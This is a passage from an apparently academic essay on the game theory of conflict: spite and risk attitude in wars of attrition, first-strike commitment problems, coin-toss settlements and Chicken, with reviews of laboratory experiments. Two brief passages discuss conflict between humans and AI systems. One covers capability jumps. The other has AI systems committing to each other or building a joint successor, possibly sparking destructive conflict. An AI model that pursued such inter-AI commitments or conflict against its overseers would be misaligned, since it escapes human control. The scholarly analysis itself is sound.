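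Free destruction has a different weakness as a measure of $q$. It counts everyone who would rather see the other person worse off, even if that preference is too slight to affect bargaining much. Very cheap destruction has the same weakness. Someone who burns money at a price of 0.02 has a spite weight of at least 0.02, and a B with that weight would accept 30.8 instead of 30. At a price of 0.25, the highest that Zizzo and Oswald tried, the weight must be at least 0.25. A B with exactly that weight would accept 38, and a self-interested A would gamble on the low offer only while $q$ was below 1/5. None of these results shows directly how many people have a spite weight of 0.5 or more.

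The figure of about 10 per cent is probably the best guide to a dispute between strangers, since those participants had to pay for the damage they did and played only once. Surprisingly, if A is self-interested, this figure leads to more trials than a much higher one would. With $q$ at 10 per cent, A makes the lower offer whether the spiteful people have a weight of 0.25 or 0.5, and one dispute in ten goes to court. If half of all opponents were spiteful, A would make the higher offer and avoid a trial at either weight.

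Among former spouses and feuding neighbours, the share of spiteful people may be closer to the half that Romanowich and colleagues found, but A is then likely to be spiteful too. A proposer with a spite weight of 0.5 risks a trial by making the lower offer until half of its possible opponents are spiteful. With a weight of 1, it does so until two-thirds are. In a bitter enough dispute, A may be quite sure that the other side is spiteful and still rather risk a trial than make the higher offer.

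## Spite and risk attitude in contests of endurance

Strikes, price wars and many feuds, unlike lawsuits, have no court to decide them, so they go on until one side can no longer bear the losses. Game theorists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Both sides suffer losses for as long as it lasts, and whoever gives up first leaves the prize to the other. Researchers have used the model to study fights between animals, strikes, and companies that each hope the other will leave a market.

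All of this fighting is wasteful, because the same side would have won if the loser had given up at the start. The two sides fight anyway because neither knows what the prize is worth to the other.

Suppose each side in such a contest decides in advance how much loss it will bear before it quits. The side with the higher limit wins, and both sides bear losses equal to the lower limit, because the fight stops when the loser drops out. This is a second-price all-pay auction, in which the loser pays as well as the winner and the second-highest bid sets the payment. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) point out in *Less fighting than expected* that the contest and the auction are strategically equivalent when there are two players. As the fight goes on, a player learns only that the rival hasn't quit yet, and a good plan already allows for that.

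### When a spiteful contestant gives up

In *Spite vs. risk* (working paper 2019, journal article 2021), Kirchkamp and Mill added spite to this game. In their model only the loser feels spite, as an extra disutility of $\alpha$ times the winner's gain, which is the value of the prize to the winner minus what the winner paid. The spite weight $\alpha$ is the same for both sides and lies between 0 and 1.

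Let the value of the prize to each side be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and let $b(v)$ be the limit that a contestant with value $v$ sets. When the fight has cost each side $b(v)$, every rival with a value below $v$ has already quit. The contestant can now quit too or hold out a little longer. Without spite, holding out is worth it until the extra cost equals the prize times the chance that the rival is just about to quit, which gives

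$$b'(v) = \frac{v}{1-v}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b(v) = -\ln(1-v) - v.$$

With spite the condition becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,b'(v) = \frac{v + \alpha\,(v-b)}{1-v}.$$

Two things have changed. On the left, holding out costs less than it did, because each unit the contestant spends also takes a unit from a rival who goes on to win. On the right, winning now also spares the contestant the rival's gain of $v - b$. The solution is

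$$b(v) = \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha(2\alpha-1)}\left[(1-\alpha)\left((1-v)^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} - 1\right) + \alpha v\right].$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ this reads as zero divided by zero, but its limit there is $3\,[v + (1-v)\ln(1-v)]$.

The table gives the limits on a scale where the prize is worth at most 100. Its last two columns are about risk attitude, which comes next.

| Value of the prize | No spite, risk-neutral | $\alpha$ = 0.25 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | Risk-averse, no spite | Risk-seeking, no spite |
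|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 19.3 | 29.7 | 46.0 | 16.3 | 23.2 |
| 90 | 140 | 177 | 201 | 101 | 206 |
| 99 | 362 | 341 | 283 | 243 | 577 |
| Average material loss, both sides together | 33.3 | 47.6 | 66.7 | 26.4 | 43.7 |

A limit of 140 can be rational for a prize worth 90. Quitting doesn't recover what a contestant has already spent, so only the next bit of spending matters. A contestant that values the prize at 90 will also outlast nine rivals in ten before it has spent 140.

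Spite nearly triples the limit at a value of 30 and lowers it at 99. The difference comes from the term $v - b$. Contestants with low values quit early, when costs are still small and the winner would make a good profit. A spiteful contestant dislikes seeing a rival profit, so it holds out longer. Two contestants with very high values may fight until each has paid far more than the prize is worth. Whoever wins then makes a loss, which gives a spiteful contestant a reason to quit and let the rival win. At $\alpha = 0.5$ nobody pays more than 300, whereas without spite the limit grows without bound as the value approaches 100.

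This drop at the top affects few fights, because for every $\alpha$ in the model it begins only above a value of 94. It also depends on the assumption that winners feel no spite. Kirchkamp and Mill don't consider the case where the winner also enjoys the loser's costs, as a party with an ordinary spite weight would. In that case, the same steps show that spite multiplies the limit by $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ at every value, so a weight of 0.5 would triple everyone's limit.

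Spite increases material losses even in the original model. The average material loss is $100 \times 2(1+\alpha)/(3(2-\alpha))$. The prize is worth 66.7 on average to the side that wins it. Two ordinary contestants together lose half of that fighting over it, and two spiteful contestants with $\alpha = 0.5$ lose all of it. These losses are costly conflict in the strict sense. The spiteful contestants are also worse off by their own preferences, because when $\alpha$ is below 1, even a spiteful loser would have done better to quit at the start.

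### Holding out as a gamble

Risk aversion works the other way. A contestant who holds out pays a certain cost for an uncertain prize, so someone who dislikes gambles should quit sooner. Kirchkamp and Mill describe risk attitude with the utility function $-r e^{-x/r}$, where a smaller $r$ means more risk aversion, and find

$$b(v) = \int_0^v \frac{r\,(1-e^{-t/r})}{1-t}\,dt.$$

This differs from the risk-neutral case only in that $r(1-e^{-t/r})$ replaces $t$, the value of the prize. The replacement is always smaller than $t$, so risk aversion lowers the limit at every value. The table uses $r = 1$, which describes someone who would accept a certain 38 in place of a coin flip between 100 and nothing.

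Kirchkamp and Mill consider risk aversion but not risk-seeking, which the equation also covers if $r$ is negative. At $r = -1$, which describes someone who wouldn't sell the same coin-flip for less than 62, the prize counts for $e^t - 1$, which is more than $t$. The limit therefore rises at every value, and most at the highest values, going from 362 to 577 at a value of 99. Risk-seeking mostly prolongs fights between two sides that both care a great deal about the prize, whereas loser's spite, as Kirchkamp and Mill model it, mostly prolongs fights in which at least one side doesn't care much about it.

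A different payment rule can reverse the effect of risk attitude. In an ordinary first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder pays their own bid and the losers pay nothing. With two risk-neutral bidders and the same spread of values, each should bid half of what the object is worth to them. Bidding lower is a gamble, because it increases the profit from winning but also the chance of losing. A risk-averse bidder therefore bids more than half, and a risk-seeking one bids less.

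Spite also raises bids in this auction. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) proved in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* that for every degree of risk aversion (of a standard type), some spite weight produces exactly the same bids, so the two cannot be distinguished from bids alone. For example, a bidder with spite weight $\alpha = 0.5$ offers 60 per cent of the value, and so does a bidder with utility $x^{2/3}$.

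An arms race may be closer to a third format, the first-price all-pay auction, in which each side pays its whole bid, win or lose. Kirchkamp and Mill show that spite always raises bids there. Hörisch and Kirchkamp find that risk aversion lowers the bids of weak contestants, who will probably lose their money, and can raise those of the strongest, who want to protect a likely win. A cautious opponent is therefore preferable in a strike, but not necessarily in a sealed-bid auction. A spiteful opponent is worse to face in all three formats, except at the very top of the range in the war of attrition.

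### The experiment in Jena

Spite and risk aversion push bids in opposite directions in a war of attrition, so it is a good test of which one people act on. Kirchkamp and Mill had 138 people, mostly students, play the second-price all-pay auction in Jena in June 2015. In each of 15 rounds, participants set a bid for every value from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, then saw the results of those bids in ten auctions against a stranger. Another 106 people played the first-price winner-pay auction in 2017.

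Participants also took three tests of spite: the questionnaire that Mill and Stäbler used, a money-dividing test like theirs but with six choices instead of three, and a version of Kimbrough and Reiss's auction. They then made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery to measure their attitude to risk. By this measure, 68 per cent were risk-averse, 15 per cent were neutral and 16 per cent liked risk.

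On average, participants bid about 11 points more than risk-neutral players without spite would. They overbid unless they valued the prize fairly highly, in which case they underbid. Risk aversion can't explain the overbidding, since it should have led to underbidding at every value. When Kirchkamp and Mill fitted models of spite and risk aversion to the bids, a spite weight of 0.66 fit much better than no spite, while the best-fitting degree of risk aversion was practically zero.

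Spite was less clearly the better predictor of who bid most. Participants bid more if they were more spiteful and less if they were more risk-averse, as the theory predicts. But in the regressions on individual bids, adding the measure of risk attitude improved the fit slightly more than adding the measure of spite. Spite better explains why the average participant bid too much, but differences in risk attitude mattered at least as much for which participants did so. The working paper found only that spite raised bids less at high values than at low ones. The journal version, *Spite vs. risk* (2021), reports that spite lowered bids at high values, as predicted.

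The spite weight of 0.66 is also hard to reconcile with the money-dividing test. Someone with that weight should pay 15 to make another person lose 30, and the test offered that choice, but only 12 per cent of participants ever paid to hurt the other person. That is close to the rate in other one-off games between strangers. Losing a contest may provoke spite that simply dividing money doesn't, which would fit a model where only losers are spiteful. Otherwise, the fitted weight must include the effect of something besides spite. The three tests also hardly agreed with one another, so it is uncertain what their combined score measures.

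In the first-price auction, neither spite nor risk aversion predicted how much people overbid on average. Looking at individual bids, Kirchkamp and Mill found that risk-averse participants raised their bids more steeply with value, as predicted, but spiteful participants raised theirs less steeply, contrary to the theory.

### Other reasons to bid too much

Participants in Jena could also have produced this pattern by following a simple rule of thumb and bidding whatever the prize was worth to them. An ordinary contestant should bid 19 at a value of 50 and 140 at a value of 90. Someone following the rule would therefore bid too much at 50 and too little at 90, with the switch at about 80, without any spite. Kirchkamp and Mill compared spite with risk aversion, so their comparison doesn't exclude this explanation. Spite fits the drop at the top less well than it seems to, since 100 was the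 only value on the participants' scale above 94.

Some of the overbidding was probably error, because it shrank from about 14.5 points in the first round to about 9 in the last. But most of it remained after 15 rounds of practice, and mistakes alone wouldn't obviously make the more spiteful participants bid more.

Better evidence on the motive comes from the second-price winner-pay auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and losers pay nothing. Bidders who care only about their own profit can do no better than to bid exactly what the object is worth to them, whatever their attitude to risk. A spiteful bidder can do better by bidding more, because a losing bid may set the price the winner pays. Morgan and colleagues consider a bidder who wants to lower the rival's profit as much as to raise their own. If values range from 0 to 100 and the rival bids their true value, this bidder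 should bid halfway between their own value and 100, so they should bid 60 for an object worth 20 to them.

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, tested this by changing what bidders knew. Forty students played second-price auctions in groups of four, and repeated each auction with the same values after learning more about their rivals' values. Among those who learned that a particular rival valued the object more than they did, the share who overbid rose from 14 to 32 per cent. These bidders could now raise the price with little danger of winning. Over a third of their overbids were no more than five units below the stronger rival's value, about as high as they could safely bid.

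Joy of winning, the pleasure of coming first whatever the prize, doesn't explain these bids well, because 90 per cent of the overbids were no higher than the stronger rival's value. Error doesn't explain them well either, because underbidding became rarer with practice but overbidding by people who knew a rival's value did not. Afterwards, 24 of the 40 students said they had overbid, and half of those volunteered that they had done it to cut the winner's earnings.

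In *An Externality-Robust Auction*, Bartling and Netzer (2014) replaced the human rival with a computer, a change that was too weak to work in Mill and Stäbler's lawsuit experiment. People overbid by about 10 per cent against another person and by about 4 per cent against the computer, so spite or some other feeling about the opponent seems to account for a little more than half of the excess. Joy of winning may account for some of the rest, since people who spent more to win a contest with no prize also tended to bid more. In a war of attrition, however, joy of winning should raise bids at every value, so it would not explain why the Jena participants bid too little at high values.

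Anticipated regret over a narrow loss is another possible explanation, but Kirchkamp and Mill cite a large study by Katuscak and colleagues that did not reproduce the effect in winner-pay auctions.

None of these results shows how strong spite is in a fight where both sides lose something. The losers in a second-price winner-pay auction and the players in the games with free destruction can do harm without losing anything, but in a war of attrition the spiteful side loses one unit for every unit of damage it does to its rival.

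### Less fighting than predicted

Hörisch and Kirchkamp's earlier experiment, run in Mannheim in 2004, had the opposite result to the one in Jena. Pairs of participants competed for a prize of 100 while a clock ran. Each second cost a participant an amount that the rival didn't know, typically between 2.2 and 4.4, and the first to press a button lost. Participants with costs in that range held out for about 18 per cent less time than risk-neutral theory predicts, and pairs spent about 21 per cent less in total.

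Hörisch and Kirchkamp checked whether participants were quitting early to spare each other. Most participants met the same partner six times in a row, which might have encouraged cooperation, but those who got a new partner every round quit just as early. Behaviour also didn't change noticeably over 24 rounds. Risk aversion would produce this kind of underbidding, but Hörisch and Kirchkamp didn't measure it.

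The clock seems to have mattered, because other participants, who typed in a limit beforehand as people later did in Jena, bid only 8 per cent too little, a gap that could be due to chance. The two procedures are the same game in theory, and Hörisch and Kirchkamp say they don't know why people gave up sooner when they could watch their costs rise.

This still does not explain why the Jena participants overbid in a game where the Mannheim participants, if anything, underbid. In both groups, however, bids depended less on the participants' own strength than the theory requires. This again suggests that they followed some rule of thumb, which can produce too much fighting or too little, depending on how strong the contestants are.

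Real strikes and feuds are more like the version with the clock, but neither experiment measured spite in that version. The Jena results may therefore exaggerate how long spiteful people would keep fighting while they watched their own losses mount. But seeing their rival's losses might also keep them fighting.

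## First strikes and fair draws: conflict when promises cannot be enforced

In lawsuits and wars of attrition, people fight because each side is unsure about the other. But two sides that know everything about each other can still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a promise.

Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Both would gain from an agreement to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on it. People often keep their promises because they will meet again, but that doesn't work here because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

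### The advantage of striking first

In the standard example (a prize of 100 and costs of 20 each), each side had an even chance of winning. If instead whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth 45 to either side, compared with 30 for an ordinary fight. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 45, and B only if A gets no more than 55. The range of splits both would accept has narrowed from 40 to 10, but two self-interested sides can still settle.

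If A instead has a spite weight of 0.5, its effective cost of conflict falls from 20 to 6.7 by the formula for the reservation share, so A will attack unless it gets at least 58.3. B will still attack if A gets more than 55, so no division prevents an attack.

Fearon states the general condition. Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and $p_s$ its chance if B does. A peaceful division can hold only if

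$$p_f - p_s < c_A + c_B.$$

The first-strike advantage, which is 30 points in the example, must be smaller than the summed costs, which are 40. Fearon assumes that neither side is spiteful. If they are, their effective costs replace the material ones:

$$p_f - p_s < \frac{c_A - s_A c_B}{1+s_A} + \frac{c_B - s_B c_A}{1+s_B}.$$

With A's spite weight at 0.5 and B's at 0, the right-hand side is 26.7, which is less than 30. The right-hand side is also how wide the bargaining range would be if striking first brought no advantage. Anything that narrows this range therefore lowers the largest first-strike advantage at which peace is still possible.

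Without a first-strike advantage, spite on only one side can narrow but never eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, however large the spite weight. With an advantage of 30 points, the range disappears once one side's spite weight exceeds 1/3, or once both sides' weights exceed 1/7.

The resulting fight is a costly conflict in the strict sense. If A attacks first, B can expect only 15, so B would have done much better to concede 60 and keep 40. A would have preferred that too. But A can't rely on B to settle for 40, because B could get 45 by attacking first. Powell stresses that there are always deals that both sides prefer to the war they end up with, but there may be none that both would keep.

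Fearon points out that "offensive advantage" can also mean other things. If attacking only takes fewer resources than defending, the range narrows but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war becomes a bigger gamble, so sides that dislike risk have more reason to settle. By the same logic, sides that like risk would have less reason to settle.

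He doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. In July 1914, European leaders apparently had extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had already lived in peace with the same military technology. He thinks such advantages mostly make other problems harder to solve, by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. His point about 1914 is weaker if spite is involved, because hostility can grow during a crisis while the weapons stay the same. In the example, the first-strike advantage could stay at 30 points for decades, and peace would fail only when A's spite weight passed 1/3.

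### Paying to strike first

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested whether people attack strangers only because the strangers could attack them. Two participants each had 1,500 yen and 60 seconds in which they could press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, while the other lost 1,000 yen and could no longer strike back. If neither pressed, both kept their money. About half of the participants pressed the button. In another version, only one of the two had a working button, and 1 of 26 participants pressed it.

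Unlike a gunslinger, who gains by shooting a peaceful rival, a player in this game loses 100 yen by attacking a peaceful partner. The only selfish reason to attack is fear that the partner is about to. Fearon also discusses this situation, and finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to keep the peace if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. The players couldn't talk, so their attacks are closer to miscoordination than to a commitment problem.

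Even a small chance that the partner will attack can make attacking worthwhile. Suppose that the partner will attack with probability $q$ and that both players are equally quick. A self-interested player can expect $1500 - 1000q$ yen from waiting and $1400 - 450q$ from attacking, so attacking pays more once $q$ is above 18 per cent. About half of the participants attacked, so a self-interested player who guessed this correctly could expect to earn more by attacking too.

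Spite lowers the value of $q$ at which a player will attack. An attack costs 100 yen and destroys 1,000, so a player needs a spite weight of at least 0.1 to attack a partner who has no button. A player with a weight of only 0.05 would leave that partner alone, but will attack a partner who has a button when $q$ is above 10 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a player without spite. The version with one button therefore can't detect everyone whose spite contributes to an attack.

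Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi ran the game again with 176 Japanese students and smaller losses, in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017). Each student had 1,000 yen, and an attack still cost 100 but destroyed only 500. This time 19 per cent attacked. They suggest that people had less to fear and so less reason to defend themselves. The payoffs support this, since a self-interested player should now attack only if $q$ is above 33 per cent. But spite could also explain the drop, because the same 100 yen now destroys less, and a player needs a spite weight of 0.2, twice as much as before, to attack a harmless partner.

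### Fear or hostility

The best evidence that students attacked out of fear is that almost nobody attacked a partner who couldn't attack them. Their own ratings also suggest fear, but less clearly. In the 2017 experiment, attackers rated their worry that the partner would press first at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.7 among the others. But they gave these ratings after the game, when they may have wanted to justify what they had done.

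The students also rated how satisfied they would be with each outcome. Of the 34 attackers, 17 preferred mutual restraint to a successful attack, 12 were equally satisfied with either, and 5 preferred the attack. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* counts only those 5 as spiteful. But someone who is equally satisfied when they lose 100 yen and their partner loses 500 as when neither loses anything has, at face value, a spite weight of 0.2. The 12 may not have cared about 100 yen, which was worth less than a dollar, but their answers don't show that they acted out of fear.

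In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, Liu, Song and Li (2022) replicated the game in China with 140 students, who each had 150 coins. An attack cost 10 coins and destroyed 100, the same proportions as in the original game. When both players could attack, 56.5 per cent of participants did. When only one could, 32.4 per cent did, far more than the 1 in 26 in Japan.

It would be surprising if a third of Chinese students were that spiteful towards strangers when so few Japanese students were. The instructions may partly explain the result. Participants read that they should protect their capital and that the button was a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, so some may have pressed it even when there was nothing to stop.

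Liu and colleagues then added a blue button, which also disabled the partner but cost each player only 10 coins. The original red button cost the attacker the same 10 coins, so the only reason to prefer it was to hurt the partner more.

| | Both can attack | Only one can attack |
|---|---|---|
| Red button, no blue button available | 56.5% | 32.4% |
| Red button, blue button available | 13.0% | 16.9% |
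| Blue button | 46.4% | 11.3% |
| Neither, blue button available | 40.6% | 71.8% |

When both players could attack, most of those who pressed a button chose the blue one, as they would if they wanted safety. Between 13 and 17 per cent still chose the red one, and a threat from the partner did not significantly change that share. We would expect this if these people were spiteful, and the share is close to the roughly 10 per cent who pay to destroy a stranger's money in other one-off games. However, 11 per cent pressed the blue button when the partner was no threat. A player who understood the game would need a spite weight of 1 to do that, so some participants were probably confused.

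In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) used a similar test with 320 students in the United States, China and Japan, who each faced an anonymous partner from each country. In all three countries, students who expected more attacks from foreigners were more likely to attack them. The Americans expected about half of their partners to attack, twice the 25 per cent at which attacking became profitable in this version of the game. Jing and colleagues then let the attackers switch to a blue button, and most did. Still, 24 per cent of all the Japanese students kept to the red button against a Chinese partner, as did 15 per cent of all the Chinese students against a Japanese partner. Some of them may not have bothered to change their decision.

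Fear and hostility are also hard to separate because hostility can cause fear. Chinese and Japanese students who saw foreigners as less warm expected more attacks from them and also attacked them more often. A person may therefore strike first out of real fear, but feel that fear only because they dislike the other side.

Experiments in which groups play the game give less support to fear as an explanation. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found that attacks were most common when a group of three faced a single person. They had expected people to attack most when facing a group, because groups are more frightening. In the first of three experiments in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, Song (2023) found that a threat made participants in a group version of the game more fearful but did not change how often they attacked.

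The most likely explanation for attacks between individuals is that most attackers act out of fear and a minority out of spite. But the spiteful minority can lead many others to attack. Suppose that 13 per cent of people in the original game attack out of spite. If another 6 per cent attack because they fear meeting one of them, the total is 19 per cent, and attacking becomes the better choice for every self-interested player. In an experiment, most of the attackers would then truthfully say that they had acted in self-defence.

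### When power shifts slowly

Powell treats a first-strike advantage as a sudden shift in power, because a side that negotiates instead of attacking gives the other side the chance to strike first. The same reasoning applies to slower shifts, as when one country's economy grows faster than another's.

Suppose the prize yields 100 a year, a war would cost each side 20 a year, and A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 85 per cent. Both sides care mainly about the long run. Once A is strong, it will accept no less than 65 a year, so B can get at most 35. Fighting now would give B 30 a year on average, so B has no reason to attack.

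If B has a spite weight of 0.5, it insists on 43.3 and attacks while it still can. If A has that spite weight instead, B still attacks, even though B is an ordinary bargainer. Once A is strong, it will demand at least 78.3, leaving B at most 21.7, which is less than B can get by fighting now.

Effective costs can therefore replace material ones here too. If both sides are patient enough, B will attack when the coming shift in A's chance of winning exceeds the sum of their effective costs. That sum is 40 points for two ordinary sides and 26.7 if either has a spite weight of 0.5. Fearon emphasises that the declining side in such a war fights because it dislikes the peace it would otherwise have to accept, and need not fear a later attack.

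Goldstein expects this problem to be severe between humans and AI systems because AI capabilities may grow in sudden jumps, and he proposes capping the increases. The size of a safe increase depends on the effective costs, and therefore on motives that he leaves out of his analysis.

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the theory in the laboratory. Two players divide a resource over several rounds. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the proposal is rejected, both players pay a cost and a lottery gives the whole resource to one of them. The players know their chances in this lottery will change later. Tingley varied how likely the game was to continue for another round.

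This model predicts more conflict when players are likely to meet again, whereas studies of cooperation often find that people treat each other better in that situation. Suppose that each round is worth 100, that a fight costs each side 20 once, and that the proposer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 85 per cent after the first round. If each round has a 50 per cent chance of leading to another, the other player can get up to 105 by accepting the proposer's offer and only 80 by fighting. If the chance is 70 per cent, accepting is worth at most 121 and fighting is worth 147. A longer future gives the stronger proposer more rounds in which to take advantage of the other player, and makes an early victory more valuable.

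As the model predicts, negotiations broke down more often when another round was more likely, particularly once participants had some experience with the game. Some participants may have rejected offers out of spite or a sense of unfairness, but neither motive would obviously grow stronger because the game was likely to continue. Tingley also cites an independent experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, using a different model, in which a longer future again made people less cooperative.

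Spite has little effect in this version because the fight causes losses only once, while the prize returns every round. In the example, an ordinary player fights if the chance of another round is above about 62 per cent, and a player with a spite weight of 0.5 fights if it is above 60 per cent. Spite matters much more when a war keeps destroying part of the prize every year.

### Settling by lot

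A taste for risk creates a different commitment problem. In the standard example, the winner of a fight ends up with 80 and the loser with −20. Suppose that an agent's utility is the square of its payoff plus 20, so that winning is worth $100^2 = 10{,}000$ and losing is worth nothing. With an even chance of winning, the fight is worth 5,000 on average. A certain share $x$ is equally good when

$$(x+20)^2 = 5000, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 50.7.$$

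The agent's reservation share has risen from 30 to 50.7, although its costs and chance of winning haven't changed. It wants more than its average winnings of 30 because settling means giving up the chance to win 80. Two such agents can't both get 50.7 out of 100, so no certain split will satisfy them.

The table shows how the reservation share changes if the utility function has an exponent other than 2. Someone with an exponent of 1 is neutral about risk, and someone with a lower exponent dislikes it.

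| Exponent | Least each side accepts | Range for two such sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 to 95 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 1.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 to 57.0 |
| 2 | 50.7 | none |
| 3 | 59.4 | none |

A risk-seeker with an exponent of 2 can still settle with a risk-neutral opponent, who will let it have up to 70. But if the exponent is above about 6.6, one side's taste for risk is enough to close the range, which one side's spite can't do.

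Fearon concluded that the bargaining range might disappear if the sides liked risk. Powell disagrees, because the two sides could toss a coin for the undamaged prize. The winner would get 100 instead of 80, and the loser would get 0 instead of −20. Anyone who prefers more to less will prefer the toss to the fight, whatever they think of gambling. For the two risk-seekers in the example, the toss is worth 7,400 on average and the fight 5,000.

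After the toss, the loser has nothing, which is worth 400 by its own utility function, but it can still start a fight worth 5,000. A risk-neutral loser would want to fight too, since it expects 30 from fighting. But two risk-neutral sides don't need a coin, because they can divide the prize evenly and neither will have a reason to break the agreement. When two risk-seekers divide the prize, one always gets 50 or less and would rather fight. Risk-seeking sides therefore need an enforceable promise to settle a dispute that risk-neutral sides could settle without one. Powell compares the toss to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

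His argument doesn't cover strong spite. The toss saves each side 20, and a side with a spite weight above 1 dislikes the other's saving more than it values its own. Two such sides would turn down the toss even if somebody could enforce the result.

In practice, people who lose a toss sometimes accept it without being forced to. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, had 198 participants compete in pairs for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar. A coin toss provisionally gave the prize to one of them. If either refused the result, both spent money on a contest in which each player's chance of winning was their share of the total spending. Self-interested players should spend 25 francs each and gain 25 on average, so the loser of the toss should always refuse.

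In fact, 58 per cent of losers accepted the result, and pairs avoided a contest 54 per cent of the time. In a second version, both players first had to agree to hold the toss, and they avoided a contest 41 per cent of the time. In a third, the toss also cost each player 5 francs. Pairs agreed to it only 26 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of losers accepted the result. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that the fee put off people who did not intend to accept a loss, and that those who paid it had shown each other some good faith. But so few pairs held the toss that only 20 per cent avoided a contest, so the fee did more harm than good overall.

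These results are probably too encouraging for a dispute over a throne or a holy site, where the loser of a toss may never get a second chance. Each pair played 30 rounds together, so the loser of one toss could accept it in the hope that the partner would accept a later loss. In Fearon's example of lotteries that apparently worked in real life, Mafia families used them to allocate construction contracts, and a family that lost one contract could also hope to win another.

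If the dispute won't come up again, something else has to enforce the result. Clifton and colleagues suggest that advanced AI systems might manage this better than people do. Two systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But they may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do either. Clifton and colleagues also warn that being better able to make commitments could itself lead to conflict, because a side that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a demand.

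## Demands fixed in advance that turn out to be incompatible

Binding oneself to a demand can work if the other side hasn't done the same. A union leader who has publicly sworn to accept no pay rise below 5 per cent may get 5 per cent, because the employer can see that the alternative is a strike. But if the employer has sworn at the same time to offer no more than 2 per cent, there will be a strike that neither wanted.

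The simplest model of this is Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other. Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to insist on 70 or to yield. If both yield, they split the prize evenly. If both insist, they fight, which destroys 80 and leaves each with 10. The table shows A's payoff first.

| | B yields | B insists |
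|---|---|---|
| A yields | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A insists | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

Here each side knows the other's strength, and neither needs an enforceable promise. If A knows that B will insist, A does best to yield, and B then has no reason to change course. The same holds with the roles reversed. The difficulty is that each side prefers a different one of these two peaceful outcomes, and each must choose without seeing the other's choice.

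### How sure a player must be before it yields

Let $q$ be A's estimate of the chance that B will insist. A self-interested A expects $70 - 60q$ from insisting and $50 - 20q$ from yielding, so A yields only if $q$ is above 1/2.

Now suppose that A likes risk and that its utility is the square of its payoff. If B yields, insisting raises A's utility from 2,500 to 4,900, a gain of 2,400. If B insists, insisting lowers A's utility from 900 to 100, a loss of 800. The possible gain is three times the possible loss, so A yields only if $q$ is above 3/4.

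A is even harder to deter if it has a spite weight of 0.25. If B yields, A gains an extra 20 by insisting and B loses 20, which together are worth 25 to A. If B insists, A loses 20 by insisting too, but B's payoff falls from 70 to 10, which is worth 15 to A, so A's net loss is only 5. A therefore yields only if $q$ is above 5/6.

Game theorists often analyse Chicken by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing only its own. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, which treats both players alike, each player insists with the probability that makes the other indifferent between insisting and yielding. If the two players have the same preferences, that probability is the threshold for yielding, and the chance of a fight is its square.

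| Preferences of both players | Each yields only if $q$ is above | Chance of a fight | Average material loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 50% | 25% | 20 |
| Utility is the square of the payoff | 75% | 56% | 45 |
| Spite weight of 0.25 | 83% | 69% | 56 |

On average, the risk-seekers end up with 27.5 each and the spiteful players with 22.2, both less than the 30 that a player can secure by always yielding.

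The mixed equilibrium is a doubtful prediction of actual behaviour. Each player randomises to keep the other indifferent, so how often it insists depends on the other's preferences, not its own. If A is self-interested and B has a spite weight of 0.25, A insists five times in six, while B insists only half the time.

Clifton and colleagues point out that rational players also need not be in equilibrium, because two sides that decide at the same time may not know each other's strategies. If two self-interested players each see a 40 per cent chance that the other will insist, both will insist and they will certainly fight, whereas both would yield if each put the chance at 60 per cent.

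Preferences still matter on this view, because they determine which beliefs lead to a fight. If both players put $q$ at 60 per cent, two risk-seekers would fight, and so would two spiteful players. At 80 per cent, the risk-seekers would yield but the spiteful players would still fight, even though each thought that insisting would most likely lead to a fight. If the two players' estimates of $q$ were independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the chances of a fight would again be 25, 56 and 69 per cent. The figures in the table are therefore a reasonable rough guide even for someone who doesn't believe in the equilibrium.

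### When spite changes the game

If B insists, a spiteful A gets $20 - 60s$ less utility from insisting than from not insisting, where $s$ is A's spite weight. The difference falls to zero at $s = 1/3$. Above that, A does best to insist whatever B does.

If both sides have a weight above 1/3, they always fight and get 10 each. As long as their weights are also below 1, both would prefer to get 50 each. Chicken has then turned into the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Clifton and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma as their standard example of a commitment inability problem. They don't connect the two games this way, but it follows from the payoffs that enough spite turns a miscoordination problem into a commitment problem.

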